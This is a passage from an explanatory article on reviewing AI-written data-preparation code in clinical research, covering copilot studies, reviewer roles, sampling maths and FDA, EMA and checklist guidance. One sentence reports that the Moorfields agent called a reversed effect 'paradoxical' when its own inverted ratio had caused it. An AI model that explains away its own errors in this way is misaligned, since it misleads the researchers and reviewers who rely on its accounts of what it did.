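The agent at Moorfields planned first but still wrote faulty code, perhaps because the tasks there were much longer and it had more chances to depart from its plan.

### Five medical researchers and their copilot

Wang, Danek and colleagues also built a platform where users can ask a language model to write or correct code, and tried it with five medical researchers whose programming experience varied. The team assigned each researcher three studies of about ten tasks each. Most completed the first two studies and a few attempted the third.

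About 80% of the code the participants submitted came from the model. For easy tasks, the median share was between 84% and 88% in all three studies. For harder tasks, it ranged from 96% for the hard tasks in the first study to 28% in the second. Five participants are too few to explain this difference. They rated the platform 4.0 out of 5 for usability, 3.4 for the quality of its output and 3.0 for support and integration.

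These figures show that medical researchers will use a lot of AI-written code, but not that they can tell when it is wrong. Participants submitted their work only once it had passed every test, so a failed test was their signal to keep looking for mistakes. The share of reused code is also a poor measure of time saved, because someone who keeps 96% of the code may have spent an hour checking it or accepted it without reading it.

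### How well reviewers catch errors

To test human review directly, researchers would plant known errors in an agent's code for preparing hospital records, have clinicians, data engineers and statisticians review the code, and record which errors the reviewers found and how long they took. None of the experiments described so far did this, so the evidence on human review of clinical data preparation is indirect.

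Expert reviewers can miss coding errors. The co-authors, internal reviewers and journal reviewers of the survey of family doctors all missed an answer recoded from "not applicable" to "yes". At Moorfields, a clinician approved summaries of several faulty analyses after comparing them only with the original article, a check that can't reveal most coding errors. OpenScientist's reviewers read the scripts and found serious errors, such as blanks read as zeros, but they had their own results to compare against.

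Confidence in AI may also make people less careful. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers who gave 936 examples of using generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts and didn't test whether they missed errors. Another possible explanation is that people trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. The findings are still a reason to choose reviewers who could do the work themselves.

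Asking the agent to explain its work may not help. Sivaraman (2026) warns that explanations from language models can make people rely more on an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. The Moorfields agent, for instance, called a reversed effect paradoxical when an inverted ratio in its output had caused the reversal. Sivaraman recommends designing the work around intermediate products that users can inspect and correct. For clinical data, these could be a list of candidate codes, a count of patients after each rule, or one patient's rows beside the original entries.

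### What each specialist should check

The table divides the work among roles according to the errors in the earlier experiments. Nobody has tested this division, and one person may be qualified to fill two of the roles. In independent recoding, a second person writes new code from the specification without looking at the agent's code, then compares the two sets of results patient by patient.

| Reviewer | Decision | What the reviewer needs to see | When to recode independently |
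|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Who enters the study | rules in plain language, accepted and rejected codes, records of borderline patients | when several linked rules decide who is eligible |
| Clinician | What an outcome or score means | the specification and a few patients worked out by hand | when it is the main outcome or other studies will reuse it |
| Clinician | Whether the conclusions make sense | each claim beside the statistical output | only if an effect looks implausible |
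| Data engineer | Row unit, links between tables, duplicates | queries, and row counts before and after each step | when patients have repeated events or data come from several hospitals |
| Data engineer | Codes, units and times | units by hospital and year, and when each value became available | when a few columns drive the result |
| Statistician | Treatment groups | the original assignments beside the finished table | always in a trial |
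| Statistician | Missing values and lost patients | counts by treatment group at each step | when the groups lose different shares of patients |
| Statistician | The statistical model | the final formula beside the plan, and the log of the last run | for the main result |

Recoding is most worthwhile when an error would change the main result without looking strange. Recoding the step that swapped the groups in the COPD trial would take minutes, but recoding a whole database of derived variables could take weeks. For an early study that only helps a team decide what to investigate next, checking some patients by hand is usually enough.

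The second programmer should be a person, or at least use a different model, because repeated runs of one model can make the same mistake. Even two people may agree on a wrong result if the specification is wrong. For example, if the specification does not list death as an event in recurrence-free survival, both programs will leave deaths out.

The team should examine the patients on whom the two programs disagree. Some disagreements will come from coding errors, but others will come from two reasonable readings of the same rule, as happened when nine teams tried to rebuild one cohort. When both readings are reasonable, the team should clarify the specification and report how much the choice of reading affects the result.

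### Does review use up the time saved?

The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists vibe code* argues that a specific person must be able to defend every line of code in a research project. If that means reading every line closely, an agent may save little time. Suppose it writes 2,000 lines that would have taken an analyst 60 hours. Three specialists, each reading 100 lines an hour, would together spend 60 hours before correcting anything. Wu and colleagues had the same concern about their agent.

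Reviewers can concentrate on the decisions most likely to change the result. If 300 lines of the code select patients, define the outcome and fit the main model, three people can read them in nine hours in total. The rest of the code might produce charts and descriptive tables, where mistakes usually matter less.

Research software projects offer some support for this approach. *Scientific Computing in the Age of Agentic AI* describes eight, mainly in the life sciences. People set the goals, success criteria and tests, and agents wrote the code, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. One researcher prepared separate training and validation data before asking GPT-5.5 to speed up a program that assembles genomes. The agent cut the running time by nearly 15%. But the researcher already had a working program to test the changes against, and a team deriving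 a new variable from hospital records often has nothing comparable.

The same caution applies to a study of preterm birth that Live Science describes. A graduate student and a high school student used AI-written code to analyse data from a scientific competition and had results in about three months, while the competition teams had taken years. But the data were already in good tables, and the students could test their predictions against known outcomes.

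Reviewers also need a way to decide which code is risky. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, reports accuracy of 32% to 93% for AI-written statistical code. Models did almost perfectly on descriptive statistics and worse on complex methods such as Cox regression. Simple code still needs review, because the swapped groups and the blanks read as zeros were both errors in very simple steps. Reviewers can judge risk better by asking what would happen to the main result if a step were wrong, and whether anyone would notice, than by looking at how complex the code is.

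SNOW shows why teams need to be clear about what they checked. Its clinicians spent five hours on oversight. If the final table was about as large as the early version, which had 11,907 values, they had about 1.5 seconds per value, too little to compare every value with the notes. This level of review may be acceptable for a prediction model, but a team shouldn't describe it as a full expert check.

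Concentrated review can also miss an error that nobody expected, such as the strict inequality that removed 184 eyes at Moorfields. Automatic checks can catch some of these, and so can a random sample of patients. The chance that a sample of *n* patients includes at least one affected by an error is

1 − (1 − share of patients affected)ⁿ

A random sample of 30 patients has a 96% chance of including at least one patient affected by an error if the error affects 10% of patients, 60% if it affects 3%, and 26% if it affects 1%. A sample of this size can therefore easily miss rare errors, even if the reviewer recognises every error in it. Reviewers should draw the sample from the original records, because the finished table won't include patients whom the agent wrongly excluded. They should then add a few difficult cases, such as patients exactly on a threshold.

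Reviewing an agent's code is probably quicker than writing it if the team has a clear specification and simple ways to test the main steps. Without those, the reviewers have to work out what the code was meant to do, and it might be quicker to write it themselves.

### Exploratory research and evidence for regulators

The amount of review should also depend on how people will use the result. A hospital team might use an agent to search old records for patterns that deserve a proper study. A mistake could waste months, but nobody would approve a drug based on that search. The team still has to follow privacy law, its ethics approval and any data use agreement, and a journal may ask it to complete a reporting checklist.

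A company that submits a similar analysis to support a drug's approval faces far closer scrutiny. Regulators must decide whether the evidence meets the legal standard, and they may ask for the protocol, the code and the patient-level data. Access to patient records can be hard to arrange. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for suggestions on how companies could submit patient-level data more effectively, according to *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE*, published by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

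An exploratory study can later become part of a submission. Suppose an agent tries 20 definitions of kidney injury, and one makes a drug look protective. Documenting that definition afterwards doesn't solve the problem that the team chose it after seeing the results. The company should commit to the definition and the analysis plan, then test them on data that wasn't used to choose the definition.

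### The rules on documenting data preparation

Most documents that directly address this work are advisory. In its 2024 guidance on electronic health records and medical claims, FDA recommends how companies should assess such data when using them to support decisions about drugs. Companies may take another approach if it satisfies the law, which still requires substantial evidence that a drug works.

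In January 2025, FDA published a separate draft on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The US health department's entry for the draft carries a notice that its contents lack the force of law. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists the document as a draft. A final version would normally be advisory too.

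In the draft, FDA recommends that a company first define the question and the AI model's role in answering it. The company then judges the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. If an agent alone identifies heart attacks for the main study of a drug, the risk is high. If it only suggests possible cases and two doctors check every patient's full record, the decision depends on it much less. The company then plans tests to match the risk, runs them, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

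FDA may revise its approach. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the agency's drug centre has added AI to its list of planned guidance. But Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. FDA (2026) now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", under an executive order, which matters when searching for its latest documents.

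In a 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) states that the company seeking approval is responsible for its models, datasets and data processing. The paper doesn't create new legal duties. When a company uses AI to transform or analyse data in a clinical trial, EMA treats that as part of the statistical analysis, so the usual statistical principles apply. In January 2026, EMA and FDA issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which are also advisory (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*).

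Academic researchers are more likely to encounter two reporting checklists. RECORD, from 2015, covers observational studies that use routinely collected health data. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers studies that develop or test prediction models. A journal can require a completed checklist for publication, although neither checklist is a law.

| Document | Does it bind? | What to document about data preparation |
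|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on health records, 2024 | no | how the team cleaned and transformed the data, how this could affect the results, and how it validated any AI used to extract information |
| FDA draft on AI, 2025 | no | the model's role, the data used to build and test it, how the team processed those data, and the test results |
| EMA reflection paper, 2024 | no, though EU medicines law does | the full processing steps, fixed before the final test |
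| Joint FDA and EMA principles, 2026 | no | data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions, in a form that others can trace |
| RECORD, 2015 | only if a journal or funder requires it | codes and rules for selecting patients and defining variables, cleaning methods, and links between databases |
| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | only if a journal or funder requires it | processing and quality checks, how and when each predictor was measured, missing data, and whether the code is available |

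These documents cover much of what went wrong in the experiments. A full list of codes, reported under RECORD, would have helped the teams that tried to reproduce published cohorts. TRIPOD+AI's item on when predictors were measured should make authors think about leakage, but a result can become available well after the measurement.

FDA's draft, RECORD and TRIPOD+AI are less suited to an agent that writes its own preparation code. FDA's draft mostly concerns models that a company can train, test and describe. If an agent writes a script once and the company then runs it without any AI, it makes more sense to validate the script and its output than to estimate the agent's average accuracy. RECORD and TRIPOD+AI have no specific item for an agent that chose the cleaning rules or rewrote the code after a failure.

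Researchers can fill this gap themselves. Ahn recommends recording which model or agent they used, which tools and data it could access, what code it produced, which intermediate outputs they kept and how people verified the work. The Transmitter also recommends recording the prompts and the number of revisions. A useful statement in the methods section might name the agent and its version, explain that a statistician independently recoded the main outcome, and report that a clinician checked 30 random patients and ten borderline ones. It should also give the number of errors they found and link to the final code. If the statement says only that "an expert reviewed the output", readers can't tell whether the expert checked the patients, the program or only the final paragraph.
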